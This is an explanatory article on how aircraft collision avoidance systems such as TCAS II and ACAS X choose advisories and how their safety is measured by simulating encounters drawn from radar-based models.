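# Safety validation of aircraft collision avoidance systems by simulation

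## What collision avoidance systems do and how their safety is measured

An airborne collision avoidance system is a computer on an aircraft that tracks nearby traffic and tells the pilot how to manoeuvre when a collision looks possible within about the next minute. On some uncrewed aircraft it can steer directly. Airliners have carried these systems since the 1990s, and nearly all of them are TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which follows a large set of rules that engineers wrote and revised by hand. The usual version today is 7.1. The *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, reports that at least 25,000 aircraft carry TCAS II. A successor family, ACAS X, replaces the central rules with a table of numbers that a computer calculated in advance. The safety case for both depends largely on simulation, because mid-air collisions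 are very rare and nobody can stage one as a test.

### The last of three layers

Airspace design is the first safeguard against collisions. For example, eastbound flights use altitudes in odd thousands of feet and westbound flights use even thousands. Air traffic controllers are the second, instructing pilots so that aircraft stay at least a set distance apart. Near small airfields without a controller, pilots look out for other aircraft and keep their distance by eye. Collision avoidance systems are the last safeguard, for when the first two have failed.

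Midair collisions drove the development of collision avoidance systems. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and later collisions over San Diego (1978) and Cerritos, California (1986) led to laws requiring large aircraft to carry an onboard system, as Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) recount in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. The system works independently of air traffic control, so a controller's mistake does not disable it. If its instructions conflict with the controller's, pilots must follow the system. In 2002, one crew followed the controller instead, and two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany.

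### Tracking, warning and coordinating

The system's main source of information is the transponder, a radio on each aircraft that answers queries. TCAS II sends a query every second or every five seconds, depending on how threatening the other aircraft is. The delay before the answer gives the range, and the answer contains the altitude in rounded steps. TCAS II estimates bearing by comparing the signal across antenna elements, but the estimate is poor. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) uses the standard error model, in which the standard deviation is 10 degrees for bearing and 50 feet for range. At three nautical miles, 10 degrees is roughly half a mile sideways. This is one reason TCAS II only tells pilots to go up or down. Airliners also manoeuvre better vertically than horizontally, and a vertical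 manoeuvre leaves them on their route.

ACAS X can also use ADS-B, broadcasts in which an aircraft reports its satellite-derived position and velocity, but it checks them against transponder replies before acting on them. TCAS II cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. In 2006, a business jet flying over Brazil hit a Boeing 737 at the same altitude after the jet's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing. The collision killed all 154 people on the 737.

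Collision avoidance systems give two levels of warning. A traffic advisory (TA) points out nearby traffic so that the pilot can look for the other aircraft and get ready, but it does not instruct the pilot to manoeuvre. A resolution advisory (RA) gives an instruction, such as "climb" or "level off", and a range of vertical rates to fly within. Engineers call the aircraft carrying the system under study the ownship, and the one it must avoid the intruder.

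If both aircraft carry a system, their computers exchange messages over the transponder link so that they don't both climb. In the simple account that Katz and colleagues give, the aircraft with the lower transponder address picks its own advisory and sends "do not climb" or "do not descend", and the other aircraft chooses only among advisories that comply with that message. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that in TCAS II, the aircraft that first detects the threat usually chooses, and the addresses determine which aircraft prevails if their choices conflict. Turns are harder to coordinate because two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn right or both turn left, while an overtaking pair should turn in opposite directions. The ACAS X version for large drones therefore has a separate table just for choosing the message.

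### How TCAS II chooses an advisory

TCAS II first estimates how soon the two aircraft will meet by dividing the range by the closing speed. The result is a time called tau. An intruder five nautical miles away and closing at 600 knots has a tau of 30 seconds. An RA becomes possible when tau falls below a threshold that increases with altitude. Tau stays misleadingly large when an intruder closes very slowly, so the rules also set a minimum distance. A second test covers altitude, using either the time until the aircraft reach the same height or their current vertical separation. According to slides from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, both the horizontal and the vertical condition must hold before an RA appears.

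TCAS II next chooses a direction, or "sense", for the maneuver. It extends the intruder's path as a straight line and calculates two paths for the ownship, a climb and a descent at 1,500 feet per minute. Both allow five seconds for the pilot to react, followed by a vertical acceleration of a quarter of normal gravity until the aircraft reaches the target rate. TCAS II chooses the direction that does not take the ownship through the intruder's altitude, provided this gives enough separation. Otherwise it chooses whichever direction gives more. The required separation is a design value of roughly 300 to 700 feet, larger at higher altitude.

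Last comes strength. Among the advisories in the chosen direction, TCAS II selects the weakest one that still gives enough separation.

In this example, an ownship at 10,000 feet is climbing at 1,000 feet per minute, and an intruder is in level flight at 10,400 feet. They will be closest in 25 seconds, and the required separation is 400 feet. The projections below are rounded to the nearest ten feet.

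| Ownship's action | Its altitude at closest approach | Vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 10,420 ft | 20 ft |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | 10,580 ft | 180 ft |
| Limit the climb to 500 ft/min | 10,250 ft | 150 ft |
| Level off | 10,100 ft | 300 ft |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | 9,690 ft | 710 ft |

Down beats up, by 710 feet to 180. Levelling off falls 100 feet short, so the advisory is "descend". Had the intruder been at 10,520 feet, levelling off would have left 420 feet and the pilot would have heard "level off" instead. (Version 7.1 would not consider the 500-feet-per-minute limit here at all. It replaced such partial reductions with a plain "level off", because some pilots had misread the old instruction and increased their vertical rate.)

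TCAS II repeats the calculation every second. If separation is still shrinking, it can strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse it, and the pilot has only 2.5 seconds to respond to either change. Once separation is sufficient, it weakens the advisory to a level-off.

The weak point is the assumption that aircraft will keep flying in a straight line. A real intruder may level off or start to climb, and a real pilot may take eight seconds to respond, or not respond at all. TCAS II handles this with generous margins and many extra rules, which interact. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, by 2010 there was no longer any record of why some of these rules existed, and an attempt to fix one part of the threat test had caused unexpected problems elsewhere.

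### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

ACAS X starts from a probability model of how encounters unfold and a set of penalties for bad outcomes, and a computer finds the advisory with the lowest average penalty in every situation. The mathematical framework is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a penalty.

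For vertical advisories the state has five parts:

- the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship;
- the ownship's vertical rate;
- the intruder's vertical rate;
- the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation;
- the advisory already in force.

The table reduces all the horizontal geometry to that single time, which keeps its size manageable. Versions that also advise turns use a second table that includes range, bearing, relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft, but reduces the vertical situation to one time.

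The model gives the intruder random accelerations, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Pilot reaction time is also random, with a fixed chance at every step that the pilot begins to respond. A near-collision carries a large penalty, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an RA each carries a small one. Rosenkrans (2014), in *ACAS X*, reported illustrative weights from Michael Castle, an engineer working for the FAA on the prototype: a penalty of 1 for a near-collision, a penalty of 0.01 for an alert, and a reward of 0.0001 for declaring the conflict over. With those weights, one near-collision counts as much as 100 alerts. Choosing such weights requires a judgement about what people want from the system, and adjusting them later took up much of the development of ACAS X.

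The computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach, a method called dynamic programming. At that moment the cost is simple, 1 if the aircraft are too close and 0 otherwise. For each state one step earlier, it calculates

cost of an advisory = immediate cost + Σ (probability of each next state × lowest cost available from that state)

and stores the result for every advisory. It then moves back another step and uses the numbers it has just found.

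This example of one such step uses invented probabilities and lasts long enough for a pilot to respond. In state A the ownship is 100 feet above the intruder, and in state B it is 300 feet above. The penalty is 0.01 for an alert and 1 for a near-collision.

| Advisory | Near-collision chance from A | Cost in A | Near-collision chance from B | Cost in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
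| Climb | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Descend | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

In state A, the best action is to advise a climb, at a cost of 0.06. In state B, it is to stay silent, at a cost of 0.005, because a climb would reduce the risk by only 0.004 while the alert would add 0.01. One step earlier, the aircraft is in a state that leads to A with probability 0.1 and to B with probability 0.9 if no advisory is issued. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0105. An immediate climb advisory costs 0.01 plus the remaining risk, say 0.002, for a total of 0.012. Waiting has the lower cost because the calculation includes the option to alert a moment later.

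The same reasoning produces some odd-looking features in the finished tables. When two aircraft are at almost the same height but would not meet for some time, the best action is often to wait until it is clear which will be higher. When a collision is only seconds away, the tables can have a region with no advisory, since no manoeuvre could take effect in time and an alert would only add a penalty. This region results from the assumption about pilots. In the 2010 demonstration the pilot always took exactly five seconds to respond, and Kochenderfer and colleagues note that the region could disappear if some pilots in the model responded at once.

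Altitudes and speeds are continuous, so the computer solves the problem on a grid and interpolates between grid points. The 2010 demonstration, a forerunner of ACAS X that could choose only "climb" or "descend", had 2.14 million states, and a desktop computer solved it in seconds.

ACAS X does its optimisation before flight, so in flight it only has to look up the stored costs. Because the sensors are imperfect, the true state is uncertain. The tracking software therefore supplies a set of possible states with a probability for each, and ACAS X averages the stored costs of each action using those probabilities as weights. Suppose state A has a probability of 0.6 and state B 0.4. The average cost is then 0.182 for silence and 0.040 for a climb, so the advisory is "climb". With these numbers, "climb" remains the better choice as long as the probability of A is above about 2.4 per cent. A system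 that used only the most likely state would stay silent until A became more likely than B.

This averaging is an approximation called QMDP. It assumes that all uncertainty about the present state will vanish at the next step. That is a bad assumption when actions are a good way to gain information, but it does little harm here because telling a pilot to climb hardly changes how well the radio measures range.

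ACAS X adds some costs in real time instead of storing them in the table, for example to prevent "descend" advisories near the ground or to rule out a direction that the other aircraft has already selected. When there are several intruders, it looks up the cost of each advisory for each intruder separately, then picks the advisory whose highest cost across the intruders is lowest.

The table is computed by solving an explicit optimisation problem on a model that people wrote down, not by training a neural network, and the same inputs always give the same advisory. Researchers have since compressed such tables into neural networks, which creates new problems. Kochenderfer and colleagues prove that the dynamic programming solution is optimal in the sense that no other logic can have the same alert rate and fewer conflicts, or the same number of conflicts and fewer alerts. The proof holds only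 within the model, and only if the grid is fine enough. If real intruders' accelerations don't follow the model's bell curve, the guarantee does not apply.

The family has these members:

- **ACAS Xa**, for large crewed aircraft, is the direct replacement for TCAS II and uses nearly the same advisories.
- **ACAS Xo** is an optional addition to Xa that prevents unwanted alerts on parallel approaches or when a pilot is keeping visual separation, in the description of ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, the international standard.
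- **ACAS Xu**, for large uncrewed aircraft, adds turns to the vertical advisories.
- **ACAS sXu** extends Xu to small drones.
- **ACAS Xr**, still in development, is for helicopters and similar aircraft.

TCAS II and ACAS Xa will both be in use for years. A European Union (2025) regulation lets large turbine-powered aeroplanes carry either system, and the two systems can coordinate with each other.

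### Near-collisions and the risk ratio

Simulations usually count near mid-air collisions (NMACs) rather than actual collisions. An NMAC occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment. Counting NMACs lets the simulation treat each aircraft as a point instead of modeling its shape. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs would be an actual collision.

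The main safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 0 means the system prevents every NMAC, a ratio of 1 means it makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means the aircraft would be safer without it. To calculate the ratio, engineers simulate each encounter twice with the same random numbers, once with the system on and once with it off. The two runs are identical until a pilot responds to a resolution advisory (RA), so the system causes any difference in the outcome.

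The NMACs that still occur with the system are of two kinds. Some would also have occurred without it, and the others occur only because someone followed its advice. Dividing each count by the number of NMACs without the system gives the unresolved risk and the induced risk, respectively, which add up to the risk ratio.

Kochenderfer and colleagues ran 500,000 simulated encounters in which the ownship carried TCAS II version 7.1 and the intruder had a transponder but no collision avoidance system. (Engineers call these equipped-unequipped encounters, as opposed to equipped-equipped ones.) Scaled to a million encounters, their results were:

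| What happened | Encounters per million |
|---|---|
| No alert, and no NMAC either way | 489,000 |
| Alert, though there would have been no NMAC anyway | 508,000 |
| Alert that prevented an NMAC | 2,930 |
| Alert, but the NMAC happened all the same | 61 |
| NMAC that happened only with the system | 36 |

Without TCAS II there would have been 2,930 + 61 = 2,991 NMACs. With it there were 61 + 36 = 97. The risk ratio is 97 / 2,991, or 0.032, of which unresolved NMACs contribute 0.020 and induced NMACs 0.012.

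These counts leave out altimeter errors. When the same study included them, the risk ratio rose to 0.055, with an unresolved part of 0.029 and an induced part of 0.026. The induced part more than doubled because "climb" can be the wrong advice when the reported altitudes are wrong. A single risk ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which errors the simulation included, what equipment the other aircraft carried and how the pilots behaved.

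A risk ratio also doesn't give an absolute rate. Halving the risk in an encounter that happens once a month prevents more NMACs than halving it in one that happens once a century, but the risk ratio is 0.5 in both cases. Converting the ratio to NMACs per flight hour requires a separate estimate of how often aircraft get into such encounters.

### The price of alerting

More than half of those simulated encounters produced an RA, and over 99 per cent of the RAs were unnecessary in the strict sense that no NMAC would have followed without them. TCAS II is designed to keep aircraft several hundred feet apart, and an NMAC means less than 100 feet, so it is bound to alert in many encounters that would have ended harmlessly. An unnecessary alert may still have been sensible given what was known at the time. But pilots who keep getting unnecessary instructions may come to distrust them. More than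 80 per cent of TCAS II alerts concern aircraft that are safely and deliberately apart, according to Rosenkrans's report of a talk Castle gave at a safety conference in Brussels in June 2014.

A system can be very safe simply by alerting all the time, so evaluations track operational measures alongside the risk ratio. These include how often the system alerts when there is no real danger, and the numbers of RAs that demand a large change of vertical rate, of reversals (a "climb" that turns into a "descend"), and of crossings, in which the ownship has to pass through the intruder's altitude before the closest approach.

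Reducing alerts can make a system less safe, as the 2010 forerunner of ACAS X shows. It alerted in 13 per cent of encounters, compared with 51 per cent for TCAS II, but allowed about two and a half times as many near mid-air collisions (NMACs), with a risk ratio of 0.136. The comparison somewhat favours TCAS II, because the forerunner could not strengthen or reverse an advisory and its penalty for alerting was set arbitrarily at 0.1.

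One of its failures shows why crossings are a concern. An intruder was climbing at about 1,800 feet per minute, and 21 seconds into the encounter the forerunner advised the ownship to descend so that the two would cross in altitude. The ownship began descending five seconds later, but the intruder then levelled off directly in its way, causing an NMAC. TCAS II also began with a crossing descent in this encounter, but it could strengthen the advisory as the situation changed, and the aircraft crossed safely. Banning crossings altogether would not have solved the problem. In other encounters from the same set, TCAS II failed because of its strong bias against crossings, while the forerunner, without that bias, moved the ownship out of the way. Reversals are likewise a nuisance in general but occasionally the only way to resolve an encounter safely.

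### Why flying cannot supply the proof

Katz and colleagues put the current rate of mid-air collisions involving jet transport aircraft at about one in 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year, which works out to one collision roughly every nine years. The most recent, between a regional jet and an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025, came after nine years without one.

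A regulator relying on flight experience alone would need about 1.95 billion hours without a collision to show, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that a new system keeps the rate at or below one collision per 650 million flight hours. Every jet in the world would have to fly with the system for 26 years, with no change to its software, and air traffic would change during that time.

The historical record does not show how much TCAS II has reduced the collision rate, either. Since 1970 the rate has fallen by a factor of nearly one hundred while jet traffic has grown eightfold. TCAS II very probably deserves a good share of the credit, but radar, transponders, controllers' warning tools and training all improved over the same decades.

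Test flights with two real aircraft avoid the wait, but the crews have to stay safely apart, so they can never fly the most important encounters. A simulation can start where the first two layers have already failed. About one in 321 of the encounters that Kochenderfer and colleagues sampled became an NMAC when neither aircraft had a collision avoidance system. At that rate, a few hundred thousand runs are enough to show a difference between two designs, but every result depends on how closely the simulated encounters resemble real ones.

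## How simulated encounters are built

An encounter model is a probability model of how two aircraft fly in the last minute or so before they pass each other. Engineers fit it to radar recordings and draw as many new encounters from it as a test needs. Replaying the recordings would not be enough, because they contain hardly any near-collisions. Simulating ordinary flights until some collide would take far too long. Dean, del Hierro Mosteiro and colleagues estimate in *Description of Collision Avoidance Fast-time Evaluator (CAFE) Revised Encounter Model for Europe* (2022) that measuring a change of a fraction of a per cent in the risk ratio requires about 1,000 simulated mid-air collisions. A simulation of complete flights at ten times normal speed would need about a thousand years to produce them.

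According to a 2025 review by Katz and colleagues, simulated encounters usually come from a pair of Bayesian networks that engineers fit to radar data. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory made such a model for the FAA, and the current European model builds on it. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) explains how the Lincoln Laboratory model works.

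### Finding encounters in radar tracks

Lincoln Laboratory started with aircraft tracks recorded by more than 120 radars across the United States from December 2007 to August 2008, covering about 24 million flight hours. Software searched the tracks for pairs of aircraft that met a cautious approximation of the threat test in an older version of TCAS. Most such pairs pass at a harmless distance, but engineers need these encounters to measure induced risk.

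| Filtering step | Encounters left |
|---|---|
| Coarse search for close pairs | 5,156,995 |
| Finer threat test and checks on track quality | 943,386 |
| Remove pairs in which both aircraft fly by visual rules | 599,794 |
| Remove special use airspace, formation flights and parallel approaches | 411,867 |

Formation flights (125,003 encounters) and approaches to parallel runways (10,940) had to be removed because those pilots fly close together on purpose. Pairs of aircraft flying under visual flight rules, with no controller involved, belong in a separate model.

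The model needs each aircraft's position every second, but radars near airports update it only about every 5 seconds and long-range radars every 10 to 12 seconds. The software first deletes points that imply a ground speed above 800 knots, a turn faster than 10 degrees per second or a vertical rate above 5,000 feet per minute. It then replaces each remaining point with a weighted average of its neighbours and draws a smooth curve through the results. The weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 seconds for horizontal position and 15 seconds for altitude. Altitude needs more smoothing because transponders report it in steps of 100 feet. Much of the second-by-second motion in the model is therefore inferred, and a short, sharp manoeuvre between two radar updates barely appears in it.

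### Fitting the networks

Sixteen variables describe each encounter. They include the altitude layer, the type of airspace, and each aircraft's speed, acceleration, vertical rate and turn rate. Others describe the geometry at closest approach, such as the horizontal and vertical miss distances and the angle between the two headings.

These variables depend on one another. Aircraft fly faster at high altitude, for example, and rarely climb steeply while turning tightly. If the model drew each value separately, it would produce flights that no real aircraft could make. Storing a probability for every combination isn't possible either. Even after the engineers sorted the values into coarse bins, such as "a descent of between 1,000 and 2,000 feet per minute", there were about 450 billion combinations and only 411,867 encounters to estimate their probabilities from.

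A Bayesian network avoids this problem by using arrows to show which variables depend directly on which others. An arrow from altitude layer to airspace class, for instance, means that the model keeps a separate set of class probabilities for each layer. Each variable then needs only a small table of probabilities. Lincoln Laboratory's software compared many possible sets of arrows and kept the one that scored best on a measure that balances fit to the data against complexity. The engineers allowed at most five arrows into each variable and imposed a rough order in which the airspace influences the types of aircraft, and both influence how the aircraft move.

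Once the arrows are in place, filling the tables is a matter of counting:

probability of a bin = (its count + 1) / (sum of all counts + number of bins)

Between 10,000 and 18,000 feet, the radars recorded 899 encounters in class B airspace (around the busiest airports), 12 in class C, none in class D (around small airports with a control tower) and 27,293 elsewhere. The model adds 1 to each count, so the probability of "elsewhere" is 27,294 / 28,208, or 96.8 per cent, and the probability of class D is 1 / 28,208. The added 1 allows the model to generate encounters with features absent from the nine months of data, though occasionally one makes no sense.

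This starting network describes the start of an encounter and the geometry at closest approach. A dynamic Bayesian network describes how each aircraft's vertical rate and turn rate change from one second to the next. The next vertical rate depends only on the altitude layer and the present vertical rate. The next turn rate depends only on the layer, the present turn rate and the new vertical rate.

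The starting network gives the two aircraft compatible speeds and vertical rates, but no arrow connects them in the dynamic network, so neither aircraft's later manoeuvres depend on what the other is doing. In real encounters they often do, for instance when a controller stops one aircraft's climb because another is crossing above.

### One encounter from first draw to finished paths

Kochenderfer and colleagues work through the first draws of one encounter, in which the other aircraft is ahead and the altitude layer is 10,000 to 18,000 feet. The following example completes that encounter with invented values. For each variable, the computer picks a bin and then a random value within it, but if the bin contains zero, the value is exactly zero.

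| Variable | Bin | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the upper aircraft at closest approach | 10,000 to 18,000 ft | 14,000 ft |
| Starting vertical rate, upper aircraft | descent of 1,000 to 2,000 ft/min | 1,500 ft/min down |
| Starting vertical rate, lower aircraft | within 400 ft/min of level | level |
| Vertical miss distance | 400 to 500 ft | 450 ft |
| Speed, upper aircraft | 300 to 400 knots | 320 knots |
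| Speed, lower aircraft | 200 to 300 knots | 240 knots |
| Horizontal miss distance | 0.1 to 0.5 nautical miles | 0.3 nautical miles |
| Turn rates and accelerations | near zero | zero |
| Angle between headings | 90 to 120 degrees | 90 degrees |

The dynamic network now carries the flights forward. For the upper aircraft in this layer, the data contain 85,248 one-second steps that began with a descent of 1,000 to 2,000 feet per minute. The aircraft stayed in that bin in 96.5 per cent of them, eased into a gentler descent in 2.8 per cent and steepened in 0.7 per cent. Over the 49 steps of an encounter, the chance of never leaving the bin is about 17 per cent. Suppose the upper aircraft descends at 1,500 feet per minute for 30 seconds, then moves to the next bin and continues at 600. The lower aircraft stays level. (Within a bin, the computer picks a new vertical rate only about once every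 19 seconds, because a fresh pick every second would make the aircraft jitter.)

At this stage there are two separate flights with no position relative to each other. The software shifts and rotates them until they fit the geometry it drew. When the horizontal distance is smallest, the line between the aircraft must be at right angles to their relative velocity, since otherwise they would still be closing or already moving apart. With the upper aircraft flying north at 320 knots and the lower one flying east at 240, the relative velocity is 320 knots south and 240 knots east, or 400 knots in total. Only two points 0.3 nautical miles away satisfy the condition. One is 0.18 miles ahead of the upper aircraft and 0.24 miles to its right, and the other is the same distance behind and to its left. The opening draw, "ahead", selects the former. The finished encounter looks like this:

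| Time | Upper aircraft | Lower aircraft | Vertical gap | Horizontal distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 s before closest approach | 14,850 ft | 13,550 ft | 1,300 ft | 4.5 nautical miles |
| 10 s before | 14,100 ft | 13,550 ft | 550 ft | 1.2 nautical miles |
| Closest approach | 14,000 ft | 13,550 ft | 450 ft | 0.3 nautical miles |
| 10 s after | 13,900 ft | 13,550 ft | 350 ft | 1.2 nautical miles |

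The model defines closest approach by horizontal distance alone, so the vertical distance keeps shrinking afterward. Requiring both distances to reach their minimum at the same time could make the encounter impossible to construct.

Aircraft on nearly parallel courses may already be very close 40 seconds before closest approach, and a real system would have acted before then. For these encounters, the software extends both flights backwards in time, without turns, until the aircraft are far enough apart.

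Kochenderfer and colleagues tested the model on features they had not built into it. Aircraft crossed in altitude in 12.46 per cent of encounters in the radar data and 11.42 per cent of 10,000 generated ones. Closure was very slow in 0.34 per cent of the real encounters and 0.56 per cent of the generated ones. The researchers took these results as evidence of realism, and the match is good for crossings. However, the generated rate of slow closure is two-thirds too high, a larger gap than chance would explain in a sample of that size, and TCAS is known to have difficulty with these encounters.

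### Kinds of encounter and the data behind them

The 2008 model covers correlated encounters, in which both aircraft have transponders and at least one is in contact with air traffic control. A controller has probably intervened already, so each aircraft's path may reflect the presence of the other. Engineers therefore have to fit the model to recorded pairs of flight paths.

In an uncorrelated encounter, no controller is likely to have intervened. Either one aircraft has no transponder, or both are flying by visual rules without a controller's help. The model treats the two paths as independent until someone sees the other aircraft or a system gives a warning. This makes it much easier to get enough data, because engineers can record aircraft one at a time and combine any two. *Uncorrelated Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Weinert, Harkleroad and colleagues, 2013) used data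 from 229 radars over four separate weeks in 2010, which gave about 2.3 million tracks and 295,000 flight hours.

All of those tracks came from aircraft transmitting 1200, the US transponder code for visual flight. They are also used to represent similar aircraft without transponders, for which most radars measure position but not altitude. An earlier comparison of horizontal tracks supported this substitution for ordinary powered aeroplanes.

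Gliders, balloons and other unconventional aircraft need a separate model, which Lincoln Laboratory built from GPS tracks that people had posted online. The model may not represent all such flights, because pilots who post their tracks may fly differently from those who don't.

A further model covers uncrewed aircraft that fly over the oceans under "due regard" rules, which make the operator responsible for staying clear of other traffic. There is no radar there, so the model is based mainly on positions that aircraft reported themselves. Weinert and colleagues had no model for two aircraft on instrument flight plans over the ocean, because the available reports were not detailed enough to show such encounters. They suggest borrowing from similar models and making the best available assumptions about how the aircraft behave.

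Modellers also rely on expert judgement for traffic that doesn't exist yet. Katz and colleagues give the example of urban air mobility (air taxis and similar aircraft), for which there may be too little data to fit a model. Other models cover drones and air ambulance helicopters, and some use maps of infrastructure to work out where a drone is likely to fly.

Nearly half of the encounters in the 2008 correlated model took place between 1,000 and 3,000 feet above the ground, a layer included to capture traffic circling near airports. But the model has no runways, approach paths or airways. It generates encounters typical of the whole country at that height, and it leaves out everything below 1,000 feet, where TCAS gives no RAs. To study a particular departure route, an analyst can fix the path of one aircraft, generate complete encounters and discard those that don't match that path. The other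 aircraft will then behave like national traffic in similar conditions, which may differ from traffic at that airport.

### CREME, the European model

EUROCONTROL needed a new encounter model to decide whether ACAS Xa was acceptable in Europe. Its previous safety model drew on 2,154 encounters and allowed each aircraft only one turn and one change of vertical rate. Traffic had also changed. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) lists differences that the control centre at Maastricht had noticed, including higher cruising levels, slower descents and better conflict warnings for controllers. Navigation points in the centre's system had increased from about 2,000 to nearly 9,000 in ten years.

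The replacement, CREME (CAFE Revised Encounter Model for Europe), uses over 12 million flight hours of radar data from nine countries, nearly all from 2015 and 2016. A broad search found 1,593,110 encounters in which at least one aircraft was a civil flight under air traffic control. The final safety model uses only 22,876 of these, in which the two aircraft passed within half a nautical mile of each other horizontally, in a way that might plausibly trigger an RA. A separate version for measuring unwanted alerts includes aircraft up to five miles apart and uses 191,114 encounters.

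**Removing past RAs.** Some of the recorded pilots were following TCAS. If their manoeuvres stayed in the data, the simulated flights "without a system" would include some of the system's benefit, and the new logic would be tested on conflicts that TCAS had partly solved. Aircraft transmit a message when they issue an RA, and where the recordings included that message, an algorithm removed the pilot's response from the track. This requires a guess about what the pilot would otherwise have done, and it misses any RA whose message wasn't recorded. Lincoln Laboratory had left such responses in its 2008 model because it couldn't tell which aircraft carried TCAS. Its engineers expected little bias, since American pilots seemed to respond to relatively few RAs.

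Few aircraft that pass within half a mile of each other horizontally come within 500 feet. Only about one in six would if miss distances were spread evenly. CREME's safety version moves all of these encounters inside 500 feet. Dean and colleagues justify this by arguing that only luck had kept the aircraft farther apart. The outcome of every simulated encounter then depends on vertical separation, which is all that TCAS II and ACAS Xa control.

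Treating the horizontal miss distance as luck is reasonable when nobody was watching the two aircraft. It is less reasonable when the half-mile miss resulted from a controller's late turn or from a pilot who had seen the other aircraft. In those cases the model combines the speeds and vertical rates of an already resolved conflict with the miss distance of an unresolved one. The shortcut would also be wrong for a system that advises turns, because turns change the horizontal distance. EUROCONTROL therefore didn't use it in the version for uncrewed aircraft.

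Controllers usually assign altitudes in whole thousands of feet, and aircraft slow their climb or descent as they reach them. A dynamic network without information about assigned altitudes is no more likely to end a climb at 12,000 feet than at 11,700. CREME adds the distance to the nearest standard level as a variable. It also has separate tables for climbing, level and descending aircraft, and for those with and without a controller. Performance classes prevent a small piston aircraft from climbing as fast as a jet.

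CREME samples the aircraft's speeds, vertical rates and turn rates at closest approach. It then builds the paths one second at a time, backwards to a minute before closest approach and forwards to ten seconds after it.

When Dean and colleagues compared generated encounters with more than 4,000 real ones, they found that the model still produced too few in which aircraft levelled off. They suspect that it doesn't coordinate the two aircraft well enough, as one would expect if each flight evolves largely on its own. The shortage matters most for estimates of unwanted alerts, because aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet apart are the main source of these alerts in Europe. EUROCONTROL reduced the effect of the shortage by measuring alerts on real radar encounters first and using generated ones only when the real sample was too small, but this isn't possible for near-collisions.

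In 2019 the French company Egis Avia ran two million of the safety encounters through its own simulator, and its comments led EUROCONTROL to make levelling-off more realistic in the model. A review by Lincoln Laboratory helped improve the proportions of extreme vertical rates. EUROCONTROL also fitted a new model to generated encounters and compared it with the original. This test can catch programming errors, but a model with wrong assumptions could still pass it.

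### What the models leave out

EUROCONTROL describes the encounters in its ACAS Xa study as equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours, some 2,500 times as many as the radars recorded. The extra hours reduce random error in the results but add no new information about how aircraft behave. A model can combine familiar speeds, turns and climbs in ways that nobody has recorded, but it can't produce behaviour that was missing from the data or was removed when the data was cleaned. In the 2008 American model, for instance, no aircraft can climb or descend faster than 5,000 feet per minute.

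Old data are a related problem. EUROCONTROL defended using 2015 and 2016 traffic in a 2022 study, partly by arguing that the pandemic had brought total traffic back to a similar level. But traffic may behave differently even at a similar volume, as Maastricht's list of changes suggests. The study included no future scenarios, and EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service to catch risks that the encounters had missed.

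The largest gap is in encounters with several aircraft. Simultaneous RAs against two intruders make up less than 1 per cent of observed RAs in Europe and the United States. EUROCONTROL knew of only one case with three intruders, and all the aircraft were military. There were too few European recordings to fit a reliable model, so EUROCONTROL ran no simulations of multi-aircraft encounters with ACAS Xa. It relied on American tests that used typical and deliberately difficult cases.

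Engineers can easily generate a three-aircraft encounter by adding another aircraft to a generated pair near closest approach, or by combining three independent tracks. They don't know how often real aircraft meet in those arrangements, so they can't use such tests to estimate how often these situations would lead to a collision in real traffic. They can still use them to compare how two systems cope with the same difficult situation.

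## Estimating collision risk from millions of random encounters

Engineers can estimate a risk ratio by Monte Carlo simulation. They simulate many encounters drawn at random from an encounter model and count the NMACs. The estimate varies between batches of encounters, and it can vary a great deal when NMACs are rare.

### How many encounters are enough

If k of N simulated encounters end in an NMAC, the estimated probability is k / N. The typical error of this estimate, as a fraction of the true probability p, is

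relative error = √((1 − p) / (N × p)) ≈ 1 / √(expected number of NMACs)

Precision therefore depends on how many NMACs the simulation produces. A hundred NMACs give an error of about 10 per cent, and ten thousand give an error of 1 per cent. If the probability of an NMAC is one in a billion, a 10 per cent error requires about 100 billion plain samples.

Nearly all of those samples would show nothing of interest. Engineers avoid most of the waste by splitting the risk into two factors:

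NMACs per flight hour = encounters per flight hour × probability of an NMAC in an encounter

Radar recordings supply the encounter rate, so only the probability of an NMAC in each encounter needs simulation. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, counted 0.0163 encounters per flight hour in the United States, or one every 61 hours. With TCAS II version 7.1 on both aircraft and both pilots responding, they estimated about eight NMACs per ten million flight hours. Simulating whole flights would take some 124 million hours to produce a hundred NMACs. Simulating only the encounters takes about two million runs of roughly a minute each. EUROCONTROL's safety model narrows the simulation further, to encounters in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally.

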